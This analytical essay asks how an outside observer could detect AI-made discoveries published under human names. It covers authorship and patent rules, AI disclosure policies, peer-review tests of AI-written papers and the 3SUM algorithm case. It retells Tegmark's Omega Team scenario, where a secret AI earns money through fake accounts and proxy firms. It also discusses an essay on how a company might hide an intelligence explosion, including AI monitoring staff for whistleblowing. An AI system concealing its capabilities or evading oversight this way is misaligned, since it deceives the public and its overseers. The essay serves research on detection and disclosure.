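# AI discoveries released under human names, and how an observer could tell

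## The scenario and the question it raises

False attribution means crediting people with a discovery whose decisive steps came from an AI system. Its most consequential form would involve an organisation whose AI is well ahead of anything the public can use. Instead of selling access to the system, as the large AI laboratories do, the organisation could keep it private, use it for mathematics, drug design, materials or engineering, and publish or patent the results in the names of human researchers. It would gain money and prestige without revealing its lead to competitors or governments. Nobody has proved that any organisation has done this. The question is how an outsider who sees only the papers, patents and products could tell if one did.

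A *breakthrough* is a result that specialists had sought but not obtained, such as a proof of a known open problem or a drug with a new mechanism. This excludes results that nobody had looked for, which may simply have been easy to find. *Undisclosed AI use* is any use of an AI system, including a publicly available one, that the named authors do not report. This category is broader than false attribution. A chemist who uses a chatbot to tidy a paper's English without disclosing it still made the discovery. If the chatbot proposed the reaction and the chemist published it as a personal insight, that is also false attribution.

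The *public frontier* is what the best AI systems available to outsiders can do on a given date. A proof from last spring, for example, has to be compared with last spring's systems. A *hidden capability* is an ability of an unreleased AI system that exceeds the public frontier and that its owner keeps secret. If a laboratory announces what its unreleased model can do, that capability is not hidden.

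We can use these terms to separate an everyday case from a strategic one. In the everyday case, a researcher gets the key step of a proof from a public chatbot and leaves the chatbot out of the paper. In the strategic case, an organisation uses human names to conceal a hidden capability. The two look alike from outside, but an observer can test for the everyday case by giving the same chatbot the researcher's problem and seeing whether it produces a similar step. In the strategic case this test should fail, because no system available to the observer can do the work. Failure is only weak evidence of a hidden capability, though, since those systems might not reproduce a brilliant human's proof either. Traces of AI in a paper are more likely to indicate the everyday case, because anyone with a chatbot can use it without disclosing it, while very few organisations could have a hidden capability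 to conceal.

### The Omega Team

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, opens with a detailed fictional account of the strategic case, the tale of the Omega Team, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas work inside a technology company, where colleagues see them as dreamers, and secretly build an AI called Prometheus that is good at one thing, programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. Within an hour it has redesigned itself, by two in the afternoon it has reached version 5.0, and by nightfall they have put it to work earning money.

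The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. The Omegas have opened thousands of accounts there under fictitious names, and software that Prometheus built does the tasks. They stop at about $1 million a day, because more would draw attention. Next they launch a media company to sell animated series that Prometheus makes. The company claims to buy most of its material from independent producers, and the Omegas set up fake suppliers in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, where few curious journalists will go. Staff there tell anyone who asks that the production team is elsewhere and is not giving interviews. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors indistinguishable from real ones, but the Omegas hold such films back to avoid suspicion. They also hire real screenwriters as cover, none of whom knows about Prometheus.

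A *cover explanation* is a believable but false account of how somebody obtained a result. People used them long before AI. In the Second World War, the British sent out reconnaissance flights so that the flights would seem to be the source of what they had already learned through Ultra, their codebreaking operation.

Then the Omegas turn to technology. They hire many first-rate scientists and engineers at several sites and give them internal research reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending that the reports come from researchers at the other sites. The reports describe new physical effects and manufacturing techniques, which the engineers test, understand and master. Normal research and development takes years of trial and error, but Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so the pace depends on how fast people can learn and build. Prometheus therefore prioritizes tools that they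 can understand quickly. Within two years the engineers are making better computer hardware than any made before, and the Omegas keep it for themselves.

People notice a boom in new technology. A South Korean startup launches a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as the best competitor's, and a German company announces a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Biotech groups in Boston and California begin Phase II trials, the middle stage of human testing, of a weight-loss drug and a cancer drug. People talk of a new golden age for science. They do not notice that the Omegas control all these firms through intermediaries, or that Prometheus is flooding the world's patent offices with inventions through proxies.

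An engineer in this story who developed a product from a report supposedly written by a colleague would swear in good faith that people had invented it, and an investigator who questioned the engineer would learn only the name of another site. The Omegas can disguise where each product came from, but anyone can count how many products appear and in how many fields.

Tegmark's story depends on many assumptions. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson listed the main ones: a small team that the world finds unthreatening, a system that becomes superhuman at its core task within hours, little need for hardware or task-specific data, no other team remotely close, and a secret that doesn't leak. Hanson objected that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads. He accepted that a team could stay ahead if it found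 a fast enough way to grow, but that doesn't tell us much about how likely anyone is to find one. The story also assumes, without argument, that the engineers never call the colleagues who supposedly wrote the reports, that none of the lawyers talks, and that the reports are so reliable that experiments hardly ever force anyone to start over.

False attribution could work with much less. A lead of some months in a single field and a few willing or deceived researchers would be enough for a handful of breakthroughs. But Hanson's point about modest leads also matters to the observer, because if rivals are only months behind, public AI soon catches up, and the results look beyond its reach only for those months.

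### Whether a company could keep the secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted online in 2025, makes the most direct argument that this scenario could happen. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every interesting domain. The essay describes a secret one as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

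The essay gives several motives for secrecy. A company that uses its best system mainly to do AI research has less reason to sell it to millions of consumers. Its home government may want the project under military secrecy, or the company may hide its progress to avoid that, a forced slowdown or nationalisation. Publicity might also lead competitors to race harder and hostile states to try to steal the system.

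The author raised five objections to this. Training a powerful model may require interactions with customers. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, which weakens a government's reason for running a covert project. Employees leak, and a leak becomes more likely as more of them know. Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide (the essay includes a satellite image of one large site). Finally, a company that must keep raising capital can do so more easily in public.

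The author's most developed reply concerns employees. The author asked readers to imagine a secret military project in North Korea whose staff cannot leave, take regular polygraph tests and have every conversation monitored. People resent such conditions and work worse under them, but a company can monitor AI workers completely, interrogate them and erase their memories with almost no such drawback. A few senior scientists could therefore direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to other teams, since a wave of departures might reveal the secret, and have AI watch its computers for attempts at whistleblowing. The public might ignore an employee who did speak out, having heard so many inflated claims about AI. In the discussion below the essay, one reader answered that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the system's research outputs or logs, and the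 author came to think credible disclosure somewhat more likely.

The author replied that most data centre construction would happen before the explosion began, and that a site serving weak models to consumers looks much like one running powerful agents internally. An outsider might calculate that a company has far more computing power than its public products need, but would have to know how much those products use, and the company could make them small and cheap to run.

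The reply on capital matters most for false attribution. The author guessed at a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, within a wider range of $70 million to $2 trillion, and compared it with private projects such as the Gorgon gas development in Australia ($54 billion) and with the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025. To raise money, a company could keep selling weaker models. It could also give limited access to industries where intellectual labour pays unusually well, such as quantitative finance, or compete in those industries itself. A company that competed in drugs or materials would earn its money from its system's discoveries, and would need some account of where they came from.

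The essay has no comparable answer to the objections about customers and foreign intelligence agencies. Its best argument, that AI workers keep secrets, shows how a company might build a system with few human witnesses, but not how it could pass off the output as human work. That requires people to sign the paper, give the talk, run the assay and answer the patent examiner, and each of them must either know the secret or, like Tegmark's engineers, be deceived.

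### What the leading laboratories have, and what they announce

The essay's premise that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones is out of date. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) described an OpenAI model with gold-medal-level skill at competition mathematics that the company would not release for months. Delaney and Acharya expected the gap to widen, since a company has little reason to give competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the internal use of AI, also predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems inside the company first.

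A year later Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. Its lead was modest; Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, then its top model. By November the gap had grown. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models entirely for internal use.

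So some unreleased models outperform the best public ones. Whether their owners are hiding discoveries is a separate question, and in mathematics OpenAI and Anthropic publicly credited their models several times in 2026. In February OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In the summer it credited an internal version of its next model with results on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) remarked in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had improved a longstanding bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution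 of prime numbers. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself. In a statement that Harrison Dupré (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, he openly credited the model with the phrase "working with Claude". By then OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model.

Even the year's loudest dispute over credit concerned the opposite worry, that an AI company had taken too much credit from people. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the resulting dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding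 Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that two scientists had been working on the problem when OpenAI set its agents on it.

These announcements are some evidence against false attribution by laboratories that sell AI, at least in mathematics, where a famous proof is good advertising but earns little otherwise. They are weaker evidence in the case of a drug or a battery, where the patent may be worth more than the publicity, and no evidence about organisations that have no AI to advertise. A laboratory could also publish some AI results and disguise others, and the announcements would not reveal this.

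### The observer's inference

An observer who starts from published results and ends by suspecting a particular organisation has to establish four things:

1. The rate or the style of the results is abnormal.
2. Ordinary human work does not explain the abnormality.
3. Public AI does not explain it.
4. A particular organisation has something better than public AI, and the results lead back to it.

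The steps address ordinary explanations before turning to secret AI systems. Step 2 covers the possibility that a cluster of breakthroughs came from a new instrument, a large grant or one gifted group. If human work can't explain the cluster, step 3 is to check for undisclosed use of a publicly available chatbot.

The probability that all four steps hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. An observer who is 80 per cent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four hold, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

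The second half of step 4 is harder than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged having models stronger than the ones they sell, so having a better system does not single anyone out. The observer needs to connect whoever has the system to the people named on the papers and patents, such as through an employer, a funder or a chain of companies that ends in the same owner. A leak or unexplained trading profits might also reveal a secret lead without any study of discoveries, and then the observer would start at step 4 and work backwards.

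A patient owner could defeat the inference at step 1 by releasing discoveries slowly. The Omegas held their first earnings to $1 million a day to avoid notice. Similarly, if an organisation released one disguised breakthrough a year in a field that normally sees several, the rate of breakthroughs would not look abnormal.

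## What a human name on a paper or patent asserts

Every paper and patent that an observer might count carries at least one person's name. Someone named on a paper mainly promises to answer for the work, while someone named as inventor on a patent legally claims to have thought of the invention. An organisation that disguised an AI's discovery would therefore break different rules and run different risks with a paper than with a patent.

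### Authors

Many journals, above all in medicine, follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to do four things:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the work or revise its intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
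4. accept accountability for all of it, including for the investigation of any doubts about its accuracy or integrity.

A person can meet the first criterion without having had the idea. A chemist who ran the assays and interpreted the results meets it, even if a colleague or a machine chose the molecule. If the chemist also revises the draft, approves it and takes responsibility for it, they qualify as an author. So if a company's AI designed a drug, the company could publish the drug under the names of the people who tested it, and all of them would meet the criteria. But the company would be breaking the separate rule on disclosing AI.

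ICMJE also bars AI systems from authorship, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, agrees. Its statement, reproduced in one journal's *Generative AI Policy*, adds that an AI tool cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because it is not a legal entity. These reasons concern responsibility, not contribution. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) pointed out that most publishers' rules keep an AI off the byline even if it does 99 per cent of the work. They had also invented an AI scholar called Rachel So and given it a Google Scholar profile. A computer science journal invited it to review, apparently unaware that no such person existed.

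### Disclosure rules and who enforces them

A byline lists only people, whatever the AI did, so an observer has to look for a separate statement about AI use. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. It recommends that journals ask authors at submission whether they used AI, and that authors who did describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may call for a correction and in some circumstances may count as misconduct.

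NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network, which publishes the American Medical Association's journals, updated its policy in August. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors must disclose AI use specifically in the acknowledgments and may not have AI generate references, opinion pieces or letters. Springer Nature followed in September. According to 冯 (2026), in *施普林格·自然更新AI政策*, its policy treats language polishing as low-risk, asks for more transparency when AI suggests methods or finds patterns in data, and forbids using AI to generate conclusions. Authors who disclosed that an AI had reached their main conclusion would therefore be admitting a breach, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

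Mathematicians usually post a paper on the preprint server arXiv before submitting it to a journal. Since 2023 arXiv has asked authors to report significant use of generative AI, in line with the standards of their field, and has barred AI systems from the author list. Its moderators screen papers but do not referee them. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers in two fields during one week of September. In 53, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics. In another 8 they reported only other uses, such as language or figures, in 6 they stated that they had used no AI, and 85 had no statement. If all the statements are true, the share of papers whose authors used AI for the mathematics is between 35 per cent, if none of the authors who made no statement did so, and 91 per cent, if all of them did.

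The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, ask for much more. The programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it significantly easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. Every listed author must be human and may submit at most five papers. Authors must put the paper on arXiv, disclose any substantive use of AI (copy-editing is exempt) and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee thought it would probably get 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list has 1,665.

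These penalties apply to violations a reviewer can see. Likewise, organisers of the machine-learning conference AISTATS reject any submission that lacks an AI statement without sending it for review. A false statement is much harder to catch. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI and to bear in mind that they may not admit to using it, but editors cannot search authors' computers. After serving on the committee of the algorithms conference SODA 2027, Kretschmer (2026) wrote in *On AI Disclosures* that authors who broke the conference's disclosure rule rarely faced discipline. ICMJE leaves disputes over authorship to the institution where the work took place, which in the strategic case is the organisation under suspicion.

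The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 273 of them (NeurIPS, 2026). They demanded an audit trail from authors whose papers showed significant AI involvement. This may catch people who paste in a chatbot's prose, but it would miss a mathematician who took a proof from an AI and wrote it up in their own words.

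### Inventors

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years from filing. In the United States, everyone named as an inventor must declare that they believe they are an original inventor. Inventorship depends on conception, which courts define as forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

Testing somebody else's idea is not enough to make a person an inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), a case about the HIV drug AZT, scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had thought of using the drug against the virus, and government scientists had shown that it worked in human cells. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held that the government scientists were not co-inventors on five of the six patents in dispute. By ICMJE's criteria, the same tests could have qualified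 them as authors on a paper. An inventor's name is therefore a stronger claim about where the idea came from than an author's name.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this with DABUS, an AI system he had built. He filed applications in many countries for a food container and a flashing beacon, and named DABUS as the inventor. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe the rulings as consistent in holding that only natural persons can be inventors under existing law. South Africa, which does not examine the substance of applications, granted a patent. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit reasoned that the US statute calls an inventor an "individual", which means a human being. A board of appeal at the European Patent Office had decided in 2021 that an inventor must have legal capacity. The UK Supreme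 Court ruled in 2023 that an inventor must be a person, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patent its inventions. The court added that the case might have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

None of these rulings settled how much a person must do when an AI helps. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to each claimed invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint human inventors. Merely giving an AI a problem did not count as a significant contribution. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and replaced it. Examiners now treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and ask whether a person conceived the invention. They apply the joint-inventor test only when more than one person was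 involved.

Under the new guidance, a person working alone with an AI must have conceived the whole invention, so the bar isn't obviously lower than before. But examiners no longer have a method for weighing the AI's share. The guidance also leaves open whether someone who reads an AI's complete recipe for a drug, and so has a definite idea of it in mind, has conceived the drug. The guidance directs examiners but does not bind courts, which could decide either way.

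### The incentive to name a person

Suppose a company's private AI designs an antibiotic and the recipe for making it, and the staff only make and test the drug. If the company names the AI as inventor, the patent office will refuse the application. Naming nobody fails too; the European board also rejected a version of Thaler's application that named no inventor. If the company names a chemist and describes truthfully what happened, it gives every rival the argument that no person conceived the drug. If it names the chemist and doesn't mention the AI, the application goes ahead, because the US office presumes that the named people are the inventors, and the European office, under its own rules, doesn't verify the name. The company faces no penalty for the false name at this stage, and the patent may secure it the whole market for the drug.

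The risk comes later, if the patent is valuable enough to fight over. A competitor whom the company sues can question the chemist under oath and demand notebooks and computer records. If the competitor proves that the chemist did not conceive the drug, the court can declare the patent invalid. Courts can often save a patent by correcting the named inventor, but here there is no other person to name. If the competitor proves that the company deliberately deceived the patent office about something material, the patent also becomes unenforceable. Either finding requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A wilfully false declaration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

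The declaration would be a problem for Tegmark's Omegas, whose engineers mistakenly believe that colleagues at other sites invented their products. Someone would have to knowingly sign a false declaration, unless an engineer had confused mastering the instructions for a product with inventing it.

A company could avoid all this by keeping the invention a trade secret. The law protects valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and nobody has to file anything or name an inventor. It gives no protection against rivals who work the secret out from the product or discover it independently. Castellacci and colleagues expect that AI inventions that cannot be patented as such will go either unprotected or undisclosed. They do not consider naming a false inventor, which suits a dishonest company better than secrecy when rivals can work out the invention from the product.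 That is easier with a pill than with a manufacturing process used only inside a factory. Secrecy is also a poor choice for a company with a lead of only a few months, because rivals may soon find the same thing. An observer should therefore expect false inventors more often in drugs and new materials than in manufacturing methods.

### Skilled researchers and skilled users

If authors do not disclose AI use and nobody can detect it, the people who judge researchers lose information. Castellacci and colleagues compare this with the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. A hiring committee uses a strong paper partly to predict what its author will do next. Suppose half the applicants with such a paper did the work themselves and have an 80 per cent chance of repeating it unaided, while the other half relied on a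 chatbot and have a 10 per cent chance. A committee that can't tell them apart has to estimate everyone's chance at 45 per cent, which underrates the applicants who did the work themselves and overrates the rest.

One objection is that science exists to produce knowledge, so better results are welcome however people get them, whereas chess bans computer help because the game exists to test unaided reasoning. Castellacci and colleagues reply that nobody can verify how an insight was reached if the process cannot be reconstructed, and that universities also award credit and jobs. The first reply is weak in mathematics, where anyone competent can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. The second is stronger, though a hiring committee may not mind a candidate's use of a chatbot that will also be available in the new job. That reasoning fails if a company keeps its AI system secret,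 because researchers who leave lose access to the system behind their results.

Authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. De Bie's mathematicians disclosed it far more often, which suggests that the penalty does not deter everyone, though the two counts come from different fields and dates.

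### Whether to make disclosure mandatory

Castellacci and colleagues favour mandatory disclosure of AI use because the burden of disclosing falls on the honest author while everybody shares the benefit. They would scale the detail required to the chance that an AI's error goes unnoticed, multiplied by the damage it would do, so statistical analysis would need a fuller account than language editing. Kretschmer also wants a detailed mandate, because SODA's was so vague that only a few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, would have authors report AI tools in the methods section like any other research instrument.

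De Bie asks authors to state which models they used, for which theorem and how, though some told De Bie that they refuse to name the model. De Bie also wants authors to declare any funding from AI companies and any priority access to models. For an observer looking for a hidden capability, a truthful answer about priority access would be more useful than all the other disclosures.

In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) argues against requiring authors to disclose AI use, though Turner requires it of students. Turner thinks such rules are impossible to enforce, since a detector cannot establish whether someone asked a chatbot for an argument and then wrote every sentence alone. Only honest authors end up having to explain themselves, because dishonest ones leave the disclosure blank. Turner expects reviewers to distrust papers that disclose AI use and to suspect authors who deny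 using it of lying. Turner also expects the rules to work less well over time, because no clear line separates fixing a typo from tightening an argument or supplying one.

The last objection applies mostly to writing. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) explains that ACM, the computing society behind STOC, no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with prose but still requires them to disclose AI use in the research itself. Turner and the editor of a cardiology journal that has no general disclosure rule also agree that AI used to conduct research belongs in the methods. The two sides therefore nearly agree about disclosing AI use in research, which is the part that matters for false attribution.

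Castellacci and colleagues answer the worry about suspicion by arguing that norms can change. Researchers first resisted registering clinical trials in advance, as if doing so meant admitting they couldn't be trusted, but within about a decade registration had become a mark of quality. However, a registration is a dated document that anyone can compare with the finished paper, and readers usually have no similar document to check an AI statement against. An audit trail like the one NeurIPS demanded comes closer, although authors supply it themselves.

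Turner is right that a mandate would not stop a determined liar, and an organisation hiding a capability would lie on the form. A mandate could still help the observer indirectly, because if most people who use public chatbots declared it, undeclared traces of AI would be rarer and more worth investigating. But De Bie found no statement at all in more than half the papers, so compliance would have to be much better.

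## Recorded cases of AI work passing as human work

Kretschmer based the complaint about SODA's disclosure rule on experience reviewing under it. Of the 42 anonymous submissions Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obvious, and Kretschmer did not send them to outside experts. The other half were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA requires reviewers to read only the first ten pages, which helps such papers.

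One group of authors admitted, in their reply to the referees, that a language model had written their entire submission and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past referees who did not know this, and they planned to train the model on the referees' comments. Without that admission, nobody could have distinguished the experiment from ordinary carelessness.

SODA received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected, and Kretschmer thinks AI may explain the increase. The submissions were anonymous, so Kretschmer could only guess who sent the machine-written ones, and suspects a mix of cranks, irresponsible researchers and AI companies. These are one reviewer's judgements about one batch of submissions, and they are skewed towards failures because all 12 papers were bad. If an author had taken a correct proof from a chatbot, checked it and written it up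 well, the paper would probably have been among the other 30.

### Planned tests

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic colleagues ran a more careful test of the AI Scientist, a system that coordinates existing language models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o. Given a general topic, it surveys the literature, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes a paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew all three papers, as planned.

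The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. At that rate, three typical submissions would yield about two acceptances on average, with a 97 per cent chance of at least one. The AI Scientist did slightly worse than a typical entrant. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, called the papers "okay but not great", and their faults included invented references and duplicated figures. The system could produce a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140, but it had not made a breakthrough.

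The startup Intology said that a paper by its AI system Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the standard is much higher than at a workshop. The paper described an automated way to trick chatbots into breaking their safety rules. It did not settle a known open problem. Scientific American notes that people verified the results before submission and corresponded with reviewers. Their involvement makes the case weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, but a closer parallel to false attribution, because an organisation that wanted to conceal its AI would also have people do these tasks.

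Project Rachel mainly tested whether an invented author would be accepted as a real one. Between March and October 2025, Monperrus and colleagues used AI to generate more than ten papers under the name Rachel So, mostly reviews of topics such as authorship and journal policy. Because journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, the team put the papers on an ordinary web server, and Google Scholar still indexed them. Five months after the first paper, a journal invited Rachel So to review for it. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited Rachel So, and in November the search engine Perplexity ranked one of the papers as its top source on journals' AI policies.

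These papers were not breakthroughs, and none went through peer review, so nobody established that they were even acceptable. Each carried a statement that Rachel So was an "AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile did not make this clear, and Monperrus and colleagues think the student who cited the work probably didn't realise. An observer who counted discoveries using a database of authors could also mistake Rachel So for a person.

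These three tests used AI from 2025. Current systems are far more capable, so the mediocre quality of those papers is weak evidence of what could pass today.

### Comparing disclosures with a detector

Authors rarely confess as the SODA team did. An observer with thousands of papers to sort can look for AI statements or run a text detector. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared the two in economics, using 56,585 working papers from 24 series. The main purpose was to find out whether AI was replacing research assistants. (Papers that disclosed AI use credited more assistants than other papers by the same economist.)

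For papers written after 2022, Fourie recorded whether the authors disclosed using generative AI and whether a detector flagged their prose. The detector is a classifier trained to distinguish economics articles written before ChatGPT from text by language models. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers with a disclosure, and about one in eight of the papers it flagged had a disclosure. Disclosures and flags coincided only modestly more often than they would by chance.

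Disclosures and detector flags rarely coincide because they mostly reflect different uses of AI. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned coding, data work, analysis or derivation, which may leave no trace in the wording. Light editing by a chatbot might trigger the detector, but researchers may not think it worth reporting. Fourie's own paper discloses both kinds of use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Anthropic's Claude Fable edited it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the code.

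The detector misses about six in seven of the papers whose authors say they used AI. An observer who relied on disclosures instead would miss seven in eight of the papers the detector flags, though nobody knows how many of those involved AI, because the flag only shows that the prose resembles a language model's. Neither method catches economists who had AI do the analysis but wrote the paper themselves and didn't disclose the AI's role, and these cases are the closest to false attribution.

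Fourie also looked for signs of AI use in the analysis itself. If language models tend to suggest particular statistical corrections, those corrections might become more common in papers whose authors used AI. One candidate was the Holm procedure, which guards against chance findings when researchers run many tests. It appeared in well under 1% of papers, and its link with disclosed AI use disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist.

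### A market in correct theorems

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake research papers and sell them to scientists who need publications. By one estimate, at least 2 per cent of journal submissions come from them. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warned mathematicians that a future mill could sell real results. It would train an AI system to recognise important mathematical questions and generate them in bulk, then pass them to other systems to solve. Even if these solved only a small percentage, the mill would have publishable theorems. It could use a proof checker to discard faulty proofs, have AI write up the rest, and sell the authorship.

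Ordinary paper mills risk exposure because their data are fake and their experiments don't replicate. A correct theorem has no such flaw for a referee to find. A text detector would not help either, because the buyer could rewrite the prose without changing the theorem or the argument. Journals also have no review step to check whether authors bought a paper or understand it.

A recorded talk like the one STOC requires would catch a buyer who had learned nothing about the proof. But Dolores-Cuenca points out that honest authors also give poor talks, because they are afraid of public speaking, face a language barrier or are new to the topic. A buyer who spent a month studying the proof might well give a better talk than these authors.

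Dolores-Cuenca is warning of a possibility and does not report any actual sale. Some of the experts consulted at two meetings in 2026 thought such a mill plausible within a few years, and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. The ability to solve the problems arrived sooner. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that OpenAI released 377 results in October and obtained most of them from a single prompt. A mill would still need to choose questions that mathematicians care about and find customers who keep quiet, since any of them could expose it.

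An organisation with a hidden capability could use such a mill to distribute its discoveries. The results would appear under the names of mathematicians in many countries who share no employer or funder. An observer would have to find the mathematicians' payments to the mill.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths paper

The people involved in two breakthroughs in autumn 2026 openly credited an AI system with a large part of the work, so we can ask what an outsider could have worked out if they had not.

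The first case concerns two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take a number of steps that grows as *n*² for the first and *n*³ for the second. Decades of research had produced only very small savings, and theorists had adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower either exponent, which they used to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The savings are tiny in practice, but they refute both hypotheses.

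The first page credits Claude with discovering the algorithm, and a section at the end describes how. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography and asked it to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem. It produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) in the session, with no human input. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

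The two authors then simplified the algorithm and replaced one step with results already in the literature. They turned the algorithm into a data structure that can answer questions not known in advance, which they used to refute three further conjectures. They used the public version of Claude to help with writing, figures and checking. Anthropic later used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

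If the authors had left Claude out, an outsider who had only the paper would have had almost no reason to suspect AI involvement. Both authors are experts in this area, and the new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so it looks like something they might have found. They truthfully mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches before without success, which would have read as the early part of their own discovery. Neither author's university post suggests a connection to Anthropic.

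Testing public AI models on the problem would not have settled the matter. One author later gave two publicly available Claude models Coppersmith's paper, the paper that had proposed the three conjectures, and a student's unpublished notes from 2023 on one of the failed attempts. Each model refuted the conjectures within half an hour, and a second prompt produced the key algorithm for 3SUM. Without the notes, both models failed in all three tries. An outsider would not have had the notes and would probably have concluded that public models could not produce the result, whereas someone with the notes would have concluded that they could. The successful test was also easier than the original problem, because the person who chose the documents already knew which approach worked.

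In this collaboration, the company and the two authors told everyone where the algorithm came from, so there was no false attribution. The collaboration did have nearly everything that false attribution requires: a company with an unreleased model, a confidentiality agreement, an offer of payment and two authors who could defend the result to any audience.

### The Riemann hypothesis

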